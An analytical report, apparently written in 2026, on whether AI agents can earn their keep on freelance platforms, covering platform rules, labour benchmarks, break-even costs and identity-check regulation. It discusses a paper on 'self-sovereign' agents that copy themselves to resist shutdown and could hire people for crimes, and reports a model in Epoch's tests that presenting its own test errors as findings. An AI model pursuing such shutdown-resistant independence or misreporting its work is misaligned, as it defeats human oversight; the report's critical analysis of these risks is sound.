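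Freelancers' identities are mostly checked when they open an account and when they withdraw money. Someone who opens an account gives a legal name and may have to show an identity document, and the bank or payment service that receives the withdrawal runs its own KYC checks. Between those points, the platform sees only messages and files, which are poor evidence of who or what made them. A person who has passed the checks can therefore let an agent do all the work. The payout belongs to that person, so the agent is earning money for its principal. An agent with no principal would have to use somebody else's identity.

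Most bids fail, and on some platforms each one costs money. If a bid costs b and the freelancer wins a share w of the jobs she bids for, she spends b ÷ w on bids for every job she gets. With invented values of $2 a bid and one win in 20, that is $40. If the platform also takes 10% of the café owner's $200, she keeps $140 before the cost of doing the work.

### What the platforms' rules say about AI

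Upwork has accepted AI as a tool for several years. Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) told freelancers they could use generative AI for client work, suggested a final human review, and warned that some clients might not allow AI. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* describes a later update that made freelancers responsible for being open about their use of AI. They may not pass off AI-generated content as their own original work, particularly if the contract prohibits AI.

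In July 2026 Upwork set terms for a trial in which invited users can connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy*, a page on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a connected agent can read information and draft proposals, job posts and messages without asking each time. Only the user can move money or finalise a contract, and they have to do so on Upwork after confirming their identity. Anything the agent writes must carry a label.

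ConductAtlas (2026) reports that users in this trial are liable for everything the agent does, including some actions they never approved. A proposal the agent submits uses up Connects, the credits that freelancers spend on bids, even if the user did not approve it. An agent that bid for hundreds of unsuitable jobs could therefore cost its user real money without earning any.

The trial's rules apply only to agents that users connect to Upwork. A freelancer could instead run an agent on her own computer and upload the files it produces herself. Upwork's general rules on AI would still apply, but the company would struggle to tell whether she had followed them.

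Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people small sums for short tasks, is much stricter. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* tolerates some scripts that help people use the site, but it treats bots that answer tasks as a problem because the marketplace exists for "exercising human judgment". A café owner who hires a freelancer to make a menu may not care how it was made as long as it is good, but a psychologist who pays for survey answers wants to know what people think, so an AI's answer is worthless to her even if it looks sensible.

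### Self-sovereign agents

If an agent could earn more than it cost to run, it might no longer need anyone to pay for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an AI system self-sovereign if it can keep itself running by getting and spending its own resources, and can plan and act online without people's continuing involvement. They require four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person watching in real time.
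- Resource autonomy: it gets and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single company or person can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels.

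| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Long tasks, using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its own costs | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and start copies of itself on them | Defenders remove copies faster than it makes them, or its way of earning stops working |
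| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrite, test and replace its own strategies and code | No single company or authority |

An agent reaches level 2 when it meets the break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

All the quantities cover the same period, such as a day or a week:

- E[R] is expected revenue, the average that the agent would earn if it could live through the period many times.
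- C_inf is the cost of inference, meaning running the AI model.
- C_tool is the cost of outside tools and services, including other companies' models.
- C_cloud is the cost of renting computers and storage.
- C_tx is the cost of transaction fees for cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the money wasted on failures and repeated attempts.

This list of costs suits an agent paid in cryptocurrency, but freelance work adds the platform's fee and the price of unsuccessful bids. The list also doesn't account for luck. An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money after a bad month, so it needs savings too.

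Qu and colleagues offer little evidence that any agent has earned more than it costs. They cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post, but they do not report what the posts cost to produce. The agents in the Remote Labor Index redid projects that freelancers had already sold, and none won a contract or received a payment, although Qu and colleagues write that the index shows agents completing freelance projects on Upwork.

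### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is still the best evidence on how often an agent's work would satisfy a paying client. The researchers collected finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files, the delivered work, and the time and cost. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, including architecture, 3D models, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. They left out work that requires physical labour or direct contact with the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

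The 240 projects cost $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, although Scale Labs lists a slightly higher average of $632.60. The median price was only $200, so a few expensive projects pull up the average. Freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, which means they earned around $21 an hour. The median time was 11.5 hours. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work.

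An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three experts then compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the researchers released the RLI in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate equals about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for Manus.

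Better models are only part of the reason for this increase. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. The later ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The later agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, when needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent doing the project kept revising until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. These additions make the test more realistic, since anyone trying to earn money with an agent would use them, but they also mean that the sixfold rise overstates how much the models improved.

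Most of the early failures were basic. Scale Labs classed 45.6% of failed projects as poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's, and 35.7% as incomplete, such as a video that stopped too soon. In other cases the files were corrupt, or a house changed shape between two views. The agents succeeded mostly at creating sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, separating voices from music, and finding data. Fable 5 is better at 3D work, but the Center for AI Safety still judged its redesign of an engagement ring unprofessional.

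Fable 5 was first on Scale Labs' leaderboard in July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so today's best agents would probably pass more than 15.8% of the projects.

### Why an AI judge got it wrong

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the researchers built an AI agent to do the judging. It opened both pieces of work in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four older agents, which had passed 3.3% of projects between them. They then used it to judge two newer models.

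| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated their success rates by 2.9 and 2.3 times. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. A client had asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model, and AI agents are still bad at using the software this requires.

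This error also affects estimates of profit. At an average price of $600, the automated judge's figure for GPT-5.5 implies expected revenue of $107 per attempt, about twice its $50 budget. The human verdicts imply only $38. An agent that relied on its own assessment of its work could make the same mistake, overestimate its profit and keep sending clients bad files.

### Epoch AI's work tests

Newer models also fell short when the research organisation Epoch AI tried to automate its own employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each model got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

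*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work of the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards on which Epoch would judge an employee. This score is not the share of tasks completed, and Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision every time. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

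In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its work. None met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A freelancer whose work meets 65% of the requirements may get nothing, or may be asked for corrections and paid in full a day later. Neither Epoch's test nor the RLI allowed corrections, so both probably understate what an agent could earn from a client who does. Epoch also makes its test harder as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The tasks that researchers drop for being too easy are the most promising sources of income for an agent.

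### What an attempt earns and costs

The expected revenue from one attempt at a freelance project is the chance of success multiplied by the price. If the average RLI project pays $600, Fable 5's expected revenue is 0.158 × $600, or about $95 per attempt. The last column of this table shows the average price at which each model would break even if it always spent its whole budget.

| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue | Budget cap | Price needed to cover the cap |
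|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | $950 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | $800 |

On these figures, Fable 5 would lose $55 on each attempt and Opus 4.8 would break even, although Fable 5 is much better at the work. Because the sample is only 240 projects, Fable 5's true success rate on similar work could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 20%, but even 20% would bring in only $120 per attempt.

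#### Actual spending

The calculation overstates costs because it assumes that each model spent its whole budget. The Center for AI Safety chose caps that the models would not reach on too many projects, but it did not publish average spending. If Fable 5 spent less than $95 on average, it would have made a profit before fees. Running costs are also falling. Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) An attempt that used five million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $80.

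The agent would spend most of this money on failed attempts. At a success rate of 15.8%, it needs an average of 6.3 attempts for each project that a client accepts. If an attempt costs $90, an accepted project costs $570, of which $480 is C_retry, so the agent makes $30 on a $600 job. It could also go bankrupt before a client accepts any of its projects. If it started with $900, it could afford ten attempts, and there is an 18% chance that all ten would fail.

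#### Prices and the choice of jobs

Agents may succeed more often on cheaper projects. If the 38 projects that Fable 5 completed were typical cheap ones at $200 each, its expected revenue per attempt would be only $32. This is a reasonable worry because the early successes were in logos and sound effects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer, and those projects presumably cost more. Scale Labs ranks models by automation rate, but it also has a measure called "dollars earned", which adds up the prices of the projects an agent completed and would settle the question.

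A sensible agent would avoid architecture and bid only for the kinds of work it usually gets right. Suppose it finds $200 jobs that it can complete half of the time, and each attempt costs $30. Its expected revenue is $100 per attempt. After a 10% fee of $10, $40 for bids, as in the menu example, and the $30 cost of the attempt, it makes a profit of $20. For the average RLI project, the same fee and bids would reduce Fable 5's $95 to $45. Choosing jobs well therefore matters at least as much as using the best model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2.

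A cheaper model can make a profit at a much lower success rate. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, which its developer reports can run for about $1 an hour. If it worked for 24 hours on each project, it would need to succeed 4% of the time to break even on projects paying $600, or 12% on projects paying $200, before fees. The RLI leaderboard does not include this model, but the early agents' results suggest that even 4% would have been difficult in 2025.

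#### Reviews

Reviews are probably the biggest omission. An agent with Fable 5's success rate that delivered all its work would disappoint five out of six clients. They would ask for refunds and leave bad reviews, and the account would soon stop winning jobs even if the platform did not close it. A gig account is harder to replace than a game bot's account because good reviews take months to build up and each new account needs an identity.

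An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only good work and cancelling the other jobs, but clients dislike cancellations too, and the agent would have to recognise good work. The easiest solution is for a person to check the files. An hour of checking per project at $21, the average freelancer's rate, would add $21 to the cost of each attempt, which is more than the agent's $20 profit in the $200 example.

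The RLI also leaves out the parts of a job that involve the client, such as asking what the brief means. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on tests like the RLI to come with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job. Companies have tested agents on longer work by letting them run small shops.

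### Will agents soon pay for themselves?

Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents could appear soon. They argue that agents can already do some paid work and are getting better at it, while the cost of running them is falling. An agent could keep its earnings in a cryptocurrency wallet and use them to pay to keep itself running, because some companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency. Once an agent earns more than it costs to run, it no longer needs a sponsor.

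They accept that agents cannot yet do this reliably. Small mistakes build up over long tasks, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may get worse at things it used to do well. They answer the objection that it will remain too difficult by arguing that an agent only has to be profitable in one narrow field, or only occasionally. This is a good reply, because an agent that has no work can stop calling its model and pay for little except storage. It also fits the evidence, since an agent could lose money on the average RLI project and still profit from making charts.

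Qu and colleagues' argument is weaker on competition. If an agent can make a chart for $2, a client can give the same request to the same model for about $2 and has no reason to pay $50. Other sellers can also use the model and undercut each other. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, which suggests that AI is making workers more interchangeable because a less experienced person with AI can produce work closer to an expert's. Qu and colleagues expect agents to lower human freelancers' pay, especially in junior and mid-level software work. Lower prices would also reduce the agents' revenue, so falling costs help an agent only if prices fall more slowly.

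It is also harder for an agent to get paid where there is more work. Upwork has plenty of clients, but a person has to accept each contract and withdraw the money. An agent can take x402 payments without giving a name, but most sellers in Coinbase's x402 catalogue earn almost nothing. An agent that no person directs is therefore largely limited to the smaller market, which seems a bigger obstacle than the quality of its work.

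Qu and colleagues give two reasons why someone might build an agent they could not control, even though a developer who hopes to get rich has an obvious reason not to. Independence protects the business, because a platform cannot ruin it by closing one account, and some people will release such agents as experiments. They also describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself: each copy keeps its own earnings, all the copies share a wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps what it needs and pays the developer part of any surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to come first. They are probably right, in which case the first profitable agents will have an owner who can be sued if investigators can identify them. Truth Terminal, their example of a partly self-sovereign agent, has such an owner in Andy Ayrey.

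Qu and colleagues also consider whether cloud companies, governments or the threat of lawsuits could prevent self-sovereign agents. They argue that these pressures would make such agents rarer without eliminating them, since an agent can move to another company or country and some developers will ignore the law. But ten agents that struggle to pay for a small server are a much smaller problem than ten million. They also point out that early computer viruses were rare and still had lasting effects. That comparison is a fair reason to prepare for self-sovereign agents, though it does not make them more likely.

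For now, an agent is most likely to earn more than it costs if a person helps it. The person lends an account, chooses the jobs and checks the work, and the agent does most of the rest. This could well be profitable already for simple jobs, but the person is then a freelancer using a good tool and can switch the agent off.

### Agents that hire people

Agents can also be clients on gig platforms. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, where agents can hire people for physical tasks. An agent might pay someone to photograph a building, collect a parcel or attend a meeting. Qu and colleagues don't say how many jobs agents have paid for there, so the platform's existence doesn't show that many agents hire people. An agent may also be spending its principal's money on the principal's instructions, in which case the principal is the real employer.

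Hiring people could make it easier for an agent to earn money, because it could take on jobs that it can only partly do itself. If a client pays $200 for a floor plan and the agent pays a local person $60 to measure the rooms, it has $140 left for fees and its own costs. The break-even condition does not list wages separately, but they could be such an agent's largest cost.

Qu and colleagues worry that agents with their own money could employ people to keep the agents running. They regard this as a reversal of AI's purpose. They also worry that an agent could hire people to commit crimes, such as distributing drugs, and compare this with the novel *Daemon*, in which a computer program keeps running after its creator dies and recruits people to carry out murders.

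The people an agent hires might not know that they are working for a program, or what their task is for. If each of them does one harmless-looking part of a crime, none may have a reason to be suspicious. A worker the agent doesn't pay may have only the platform to complain to. Still, hiring people exposes an agent more than renting a server does, because workers can ask questions, turn down the job or call the police.

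## What identity checks establish and where they stop

If a freelancer passes a gig platform's identity check and later lets an AI agent do all her work, the platform still has her correct name but knows little about what happens in the account. The same can happen at a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or a game with an official cash-out.

### Four questions

A business that has verified a customer may seem to have answered four questions:

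- Who opened the account?
- Who owns the money?
- Who or what is operating the account now?
- Is its conduct lawful?

Standard KYC checks mainly show who opened an account and, less reliably, who owns the money. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) is a proposed US rule that would require companies that issue stablecoins to run such checks. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, wrote it with four banking regulators and modelled it on existing rules for banks. Before opening an account, an issuer would have to get the customer's name, date of birth, address (not a post office box) and an identification number, such as a taxpayer or passport number. It would then have to verify enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

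A business largely relies on the customer to say who owns the money. An individual usually declares that the money is their own. Banks ask a company to name anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and can check the answer against official registers. But a customer who is secretly acting for someone else has a strong reason to lie.

Identity documents checked when an account is opened don't show who is operating it a year later. A correct password shows only that somebody has the password. A fingerprint scan is better evidence of who is using the account, but only at the moment of the scan. To judge whether an account is used lawfully, businesses monitor its transactions, usually after the money has moved. Monitoring may not reveal what a payment is for, since a payment for a server looks the same whether the server will host a shop or send spam.

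US law also determines who can be named as the customer. FinCEN defines a "person" as an individual, a company, a trust or another entity with legal personality. An AI agent is none of these, so it cannot be a customer. Similarly, when an adult opens an account for a child, the proposal counts the adult as the customer. The name on an account that an agent uses may therefore be correct even if the account holder never looks at the account.

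### Three cases

Suppose a freelancer passed the platform's identity check honestly and then gave an agent her login. The platform and her bank know who opened the accounts, and the money is hers, but neither learns that a program is writing her proposals. Checking her passport again would not reveal this, because the passport is hers. The platform might notice messages going out all night, but that would suggest automation, which is not a crime. If the agent cheats a client, the client at least knows whom to sue. Not knowing about the agent matters more if she has stopped paying attention, because then nobody is supervising it.

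In the second case, a man opens a bank account, operates it himself and makes whatever payments an agent tells him to make. He says the money is his, which is legally correct because the agent cannot own anything. The bank therefore knows who opened the account, who owns the money and who operates the account, but it doesn't know that a program makes the decisions. Its monitoring would show that he spends a lot on computing.

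If somebody else set up that agent and expects to collect the money, that person is the account's hidden owner. Banks are supposed to look for hidden owners, but they may not find this one unless the man tells them or the payments lead back to that person. If there is nobody else, the man is responsible for what he pays for. Andy Ayrey was in a similar position with Truth Terminal's wallet.

In the third case, an agent in an online game swaps its sword for another player's shield. Neither is running a financial business, and the publisher usually has no anti-money-laundering duties, so no obliged entity asks any of the four questions. The publisher may have an email address and a record of the trade, which could help it find a gold farm, as NCSoft did, but don't establish anyone's legal identity. The first KYC check comes when someone sells one of the items through a company required to check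 its customers. The seller may be the other player, who could pass the check without knowing that the item came from an agent.

| Question | Login given to an agent | Account held for an agent | Game items swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opened the account? | Known | Known | Perhaps only an email address |
| Who owns the money? | Known | The account holder, unless he is hiding another person | Nobody asks |
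| What is operating it now? | Unknown | The account holder, on the agent's instructions | Unknown, unless the publisher detects a bot |
| Is its conduct lawful? | Known only if something looks suspicious | Known only if something looks suspicious | The publisher checks its own rules, if anything |

More thorough document checks would change almost nothing in this table. They might expose a hidden owner in the second case, but they would not show that an agent was involved.

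### What the law requires

How likely an agent is to face an identity check depends on which companies it or its principal deals with. Anti-money-laundering rules also have thresholds below which a business may have to ask for much less identifying information.

| Channel and rule | Who has duties | Thresholds and dates | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual currency in the US: FinCEN guidance | Businesses that issue, exchange or transmit convertible virtual currency | Guidance of March 2013 and May 2019; identifying information for transfers at a $3,000 threshold | People spending their own currency |
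| Linden Dollars | The payment company that handles users' dollar accounts | Tilia took over the accounts on 1 August 2019; identity check before withdrawal | Buying, spending and selling Linden Dollars |
| Gift and prepaid cards in the US: prepaid access rule | Providers of larger prepaid programmes, and some shops | Rule of July 2011; exemptions up to $2,000 for closed-loop cards and $1,000 for some open-loop cards | Smaller cards and virtual currencies |
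| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | Banks, cryptocurrency companies and other obliged entities | Applies from 10 July 2027; full checks on one-off cryptocurrency transactions from €1,000 | Transfers that involve no obliged entity |
| International standards: Financial Action Task Force | Businesses that exchange, transfer or hold virtual assets for others | Warning on decentralised finance, 21 July 2026 | Software, and services that nobody controls |
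| Stablecoins in the US: GENIUS Act | Stablecoin issuers | Takes effect on 18 January 2027; identity rule proposed on 22 June 2026 | People who hold coins but have no account with the issuer |
| Game accounts in the US: consumer bureau | Nobody, because the proposal never took effect | Report of April 2024; proposal of January 2025, withdrawn that May | Consumer protection only, not money laundering |

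#### Game currencies

FinCEN (2013) divides people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators. A user gets virtual currency to buy goods or services and does not have to register or report. An exchanger trades it for money or other virtual currency as a business. An administrator issues it and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators are normally money transmitters, so they must register and run an anti-money-laundering programme.

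Whether someone counts as a user doesn't depend on how they obtained the currency, which FinCEN says could be by earning, harvesting, mining or buying it, among other ways. A principal whose agent farms game gold and spends it on a better sword is therefore a user. A dealer who buys gold from many farms and resells it for dollars looks much more like an exchanger, at least if the gold counts as convertible.

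The 2013 guidance does not name Linden Dollars, but they fit its description of a centralised virtual currency, because one company issues them and lets users transfer them to each other. According to iTnews' *Virtual world Second Life to enforce anti-money laundering regs*, Linden Lab had tried to avoid having them classified as a virtual currency, and in its own policy described them as a "limited license permission" to use features of Second Life.

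Tilia took over Second Life users' US dollar accounts on 1 August 2019, according to modemworld.me's *Tilia Inc., and forthcoming Second Life account changes* (2019). Linden Lab no longer owns Tilia. modemworld.me's *LL completes Tilia sale to Thunes* reports that the payments company Thunes was due to complete its purchase on 4 June 2025, with no visible change for most users.

According to Second Life, users must verify their identity to move dollars to a PayPal or Skrill account, but normally not to buy Linden Dollars, spend them or sell them on its exchange. A user who withdraws money may have to give a name, address, date of birth and social security number or government ID, according to Linden Lab's *I submitted my information to Tilia*. An agent could therefore earn and spend Linden Dollars inside Second Life for years before anyone had to verify their identity.

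In 2019 FinCEN applied the same approach to newer businesses. A company that holds cryptocurrency for its customers is generally a money transmitter, but someone who pays for goods from a wallet they control themselves is not. FinCEN also said that when a program on a blockchain accepts and transmits value, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to the program, its operators or both. Because a regulator cannot fine a program, in practice it would have to find an operator.

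#### Gift cards

The US prepaid access rule exempts closed-loop cards that hold up to $2,000. It also exempts open-loop cards that hold up to $1,000 if customers cannot use them abroad, transfer money between them or reload them except from a bank. A shop can have duties under the rule if it sells more than $10,000 of prepaid access to one person in a day and has no policy to prevent such sales. The retired teacher's $2,000 purchase at Walmart was far below that limit.

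FinCEN explained in 2013 that the rule covers only prepaid access to ordinary money. A balance of game gold is therefore not a prepaid card under US law, even if the player bought the gold with a prepaid card.

#### The European Union

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027, which should reduce the differences between national rules. It bans cryptocurrency companies from keeping anonymous accounts. They must carry out full customer checks for one-off transactions of €1,000 or more, and identify the customer for smaller ones. The regulation does not list game companies among the businesses it covers, but one could be covered if it also ran a gambling, payment or cryptocurrency service.

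#### International standards and decentralised finance

Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards take effect only if governments put them into national law, because the FATF cannot license companies itself. The standards cover businesses that exchange, transfer or look after virtual assets for other people. That would include a company that used agents to move customers' cryptocurrency, but not an agent trading for its own principal.

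In FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), the organisation turned to financial services that run on smart contracts. Many of their promoters say that nobody is in charge, and FATF found that this is often untrue. It divides the services into three kinds:

- Services with identifiable controllers must follow the standards.
- Services that somebody controls, but whose controllers authorities cannot readily identify, are also covered, although regulators may be unable to enforce the rules.
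- Truly decentralised services, which nobody controls, are outside the standards.

FATF's test is whether a person has "control or sufficient influence" over a service. Regulators can ask who profits from the service and who can change its settings, and the same questions would be useful for an agent that runs a financial service. If the agent's developer takes a share of the income or can rewrite its instructions, the developer should not escape responsibility by calling the agent autonomous. FATF does not treat software itself as a regulated provider, a narrower position than FinCEN took in 2019.

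In its warning of 21 July 2026, FATF reported that 132 of 143 jurisdictions had not yet applied its standards to the decentralised services those standards cover, and that only two of 142 had licensed or registered one. Governments have done better with ordinary cryptocurrency companies. The "travel rule" requires such companies to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer. According to FATF's update of 16 July, 83% of surveyed jurisdictions have passed laws to implement the rule, up from 73% in 2025, though FATF acknowledges that enforcing these laws is harder than passing them.

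#### Stablecoins in the United States

US stablecoin issuers already count as money transmitters, so they must collect identifying information for some transfers of $3,000 or more and sometimes verify it. They do not yet have to identify every account holder, as banks do. The GENIUS Act, passed in 2025, adds this duty. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), the Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, along with a rule on issuers' reserves, redemptions and management from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

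Separate rules cover money laundering and sanctions. FinCEN (2026) and the Treasury's sanctions office proposed the main one in April. The customer identification proposal followed on 22 June, with comments due by 21 August, and is not yet final.

Even when the proposal is final, issuers will not learn from it who is using most of their coins. Many issuers deal directly with a small number of large companies, such as exchanges, which pass the coins on to everyone else. Under the proposal, owning a stablecoin or sending one to another person does not by itself create an account with its issuer. FinCEN and the banking regulators thought that if every transfer created a customer, issuers would have to identify users all over the world, which would be "nearly impossible" and might cripple the industry.

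Their reasoning is sound, but it leaves an agent with a self-custodied wallet outside the check. If the agent receives USDC from a customer and pays a hosting company, the issuer has no duty to find out who controls the wallet. That duty could arise if someone used the wallet to redeem coins directly with the issuer, since redemption could create an account. Such transfers also worry FATF. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF targeted report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets* (2026) explains that stablecoins keep their price and are easy to sell, so criminals are more likely to use them than other virtual assets for payments that don't go through a company.

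The US government has dropped two attempts to collect more information about small or private transfers. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN withdrew a proposal to make financial businesses verify and report certain transactions with self-custodied wallets, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. The following month, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve abandoned a plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* adds that the six-year-old plan would also have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency.

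In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the GENIUS Act to exchanges (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*). Identity checks are more practical at exchanges than on individual transfers because exchanges already have customers with accounts.

#### Consumer protection in games

An April 2024 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Banking in Video Games and Virtual Worlds*, described how game companies had come to offer services that resemble banking and payments. It also said that players who lost assets to hackers or fraudsters often got little help.

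In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting the federal law on electronic payments to cover some game accounts and stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The change would have let customers dispute errors and unauthorised transfers, much as they can with a bank account. It would not have required publishers to verify players' identities, but it would have given them a financial reason to prevent theft.

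### Borrowed identities and forged documents

North Korean workers have repeatedly obtained remote jobs in other people's names. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. According to the Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Some of the people whose identities were stolen also faced tax liabilities for income they never received.

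In another case, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian man, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to a scheme that sold stolen American identities to overseas workers, including North Koreans, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. Prosecutors said he had managed as many as 871 identities and supplied accounts on three freelance platforms.

The proceeds also got into the financial system. FinCEN's stablecoin proposal cites a 2023 indictment that accuses a man of laundering North Korean workers' earnings, partly with stablecoins. It also cites a 2025 action in which the Department of Justice sought to seize more than $7.74 million allegedly laundered for the North Korean government.

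In these schemes the name on the file often belonged to a real person, so confirming that the person existed did not establish who was doing the work. An agent without a principal would face the same obstacle as these workers. The cases show that human accomplices can help overcome it, but not that an agent could recruit them by itself. They also can't show how often checks succeed, because prosecutors describe people who got through and were later caught, not applicants employers turned away.

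Identity checks also face documents forged with AI. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly in fraudulent identity documents. In its July 2026 update, FATF likewise said that criminals' misuse of AI in cryptocurrency crime is "growing at scale", and mentioned deepfakes, made-up identities and recruitment scams. Neither warning gives a failure rate for identity checks. Banks can report only the attempts they know about, so the rise could partly reflect better detection.

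Businesses can make forged documents less useful by confirming each document with the authority that issued it. This would do little against an accomplice who lends a genuine document, and nothing about an account holder who passes the check and then hands over the login. Prosecution and the seizure of funds can still work in those cases, because they depend on investigators tracing what happened after the account was opened.

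### Whether to extend the rules to games and agents

Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund want governments to impose anti-money-laundering duties on games. They think Ireland could lead, because Apple, Google and many game publishers have their European headquarters there and much of the revenue from in-game purchases passes through Irish companies. They argue that if Ireland tightened its standards, multinational companies might apply them everywhere. This is a plausible way to get a rule adopted widely, but one country's mistake could then affect players all over the world.

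Klein makes the better practical case, which is that regulators should concentrate on the point where someone turns virtual assets into ordinary money, because criminals who cannot cash out have little use for the assets. He cites Second Life as a model. He also argues that unregulated markets harm games, because people start using them purely to transfer wealth. He worries that terrorists will turn to games as governments make cryptocurrency harder for them to use, but this is still speculative.

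Klein's argument is weaker for agents than for criminals who want cash, because an agent might not need to cash out. Even so, few games sell anything an agent needs.

The cost of a duty to check identity depends on whether it covers every player or only those who withdraw money. Second Life had just under a million users when it introduced the Tilia requirement, while Roblox has 123 million a day. Roblox's 311 suspicious accounts amount to about one for every 400,000 daily users, so if a check cost $1 per user (an invented figure), checking everyone would cost about $400,000 per suspicious account. The true number of suspicious accounts is presumably higher, but many of the people behind them would pass the check.

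Even if identity checks work, they reduce players' privacy. A game company that now holds a player's email address would also have to hold a passport number and home address, which are more useful to a thief. Many honest players would have to hand over this information just to trade a game item such as a shield.

Some players would be unable to pass an identity check. FinCEN's stablecoin proposal accommodates customers without a home address by letting them give the address of a relative or another contact, but they would still need an identification number. People with no current documents could still play if the game checked identity at cash-out instead of at the start.

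Children are the hardest group to accommodate. A publisher could treat the parent who opens the account as the customer, as in the stablecoin proposal, but it would have to verify the parent's identity and relationship to the child. It would still not have identified the child, who would be the one playing. Roblox's age and parental checks are narrower, since they apply only when a player wants to send or receive Robux.

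The benefit of checking every player may not justify these drawbacks. Nobody knows how much laundering it would stop, and a player who has passed a check can still run an agent. Checks at cash-out are easier to justify, because they affect fewer people and come when the publisher or its payment company is about to send real money. If the check applied only once an account's withdrawals over a year passed a set total, a teenager could collect a few dollars without a passport, but a farm could not avoid the check by splitting its takings into many small withdrawals from one account.

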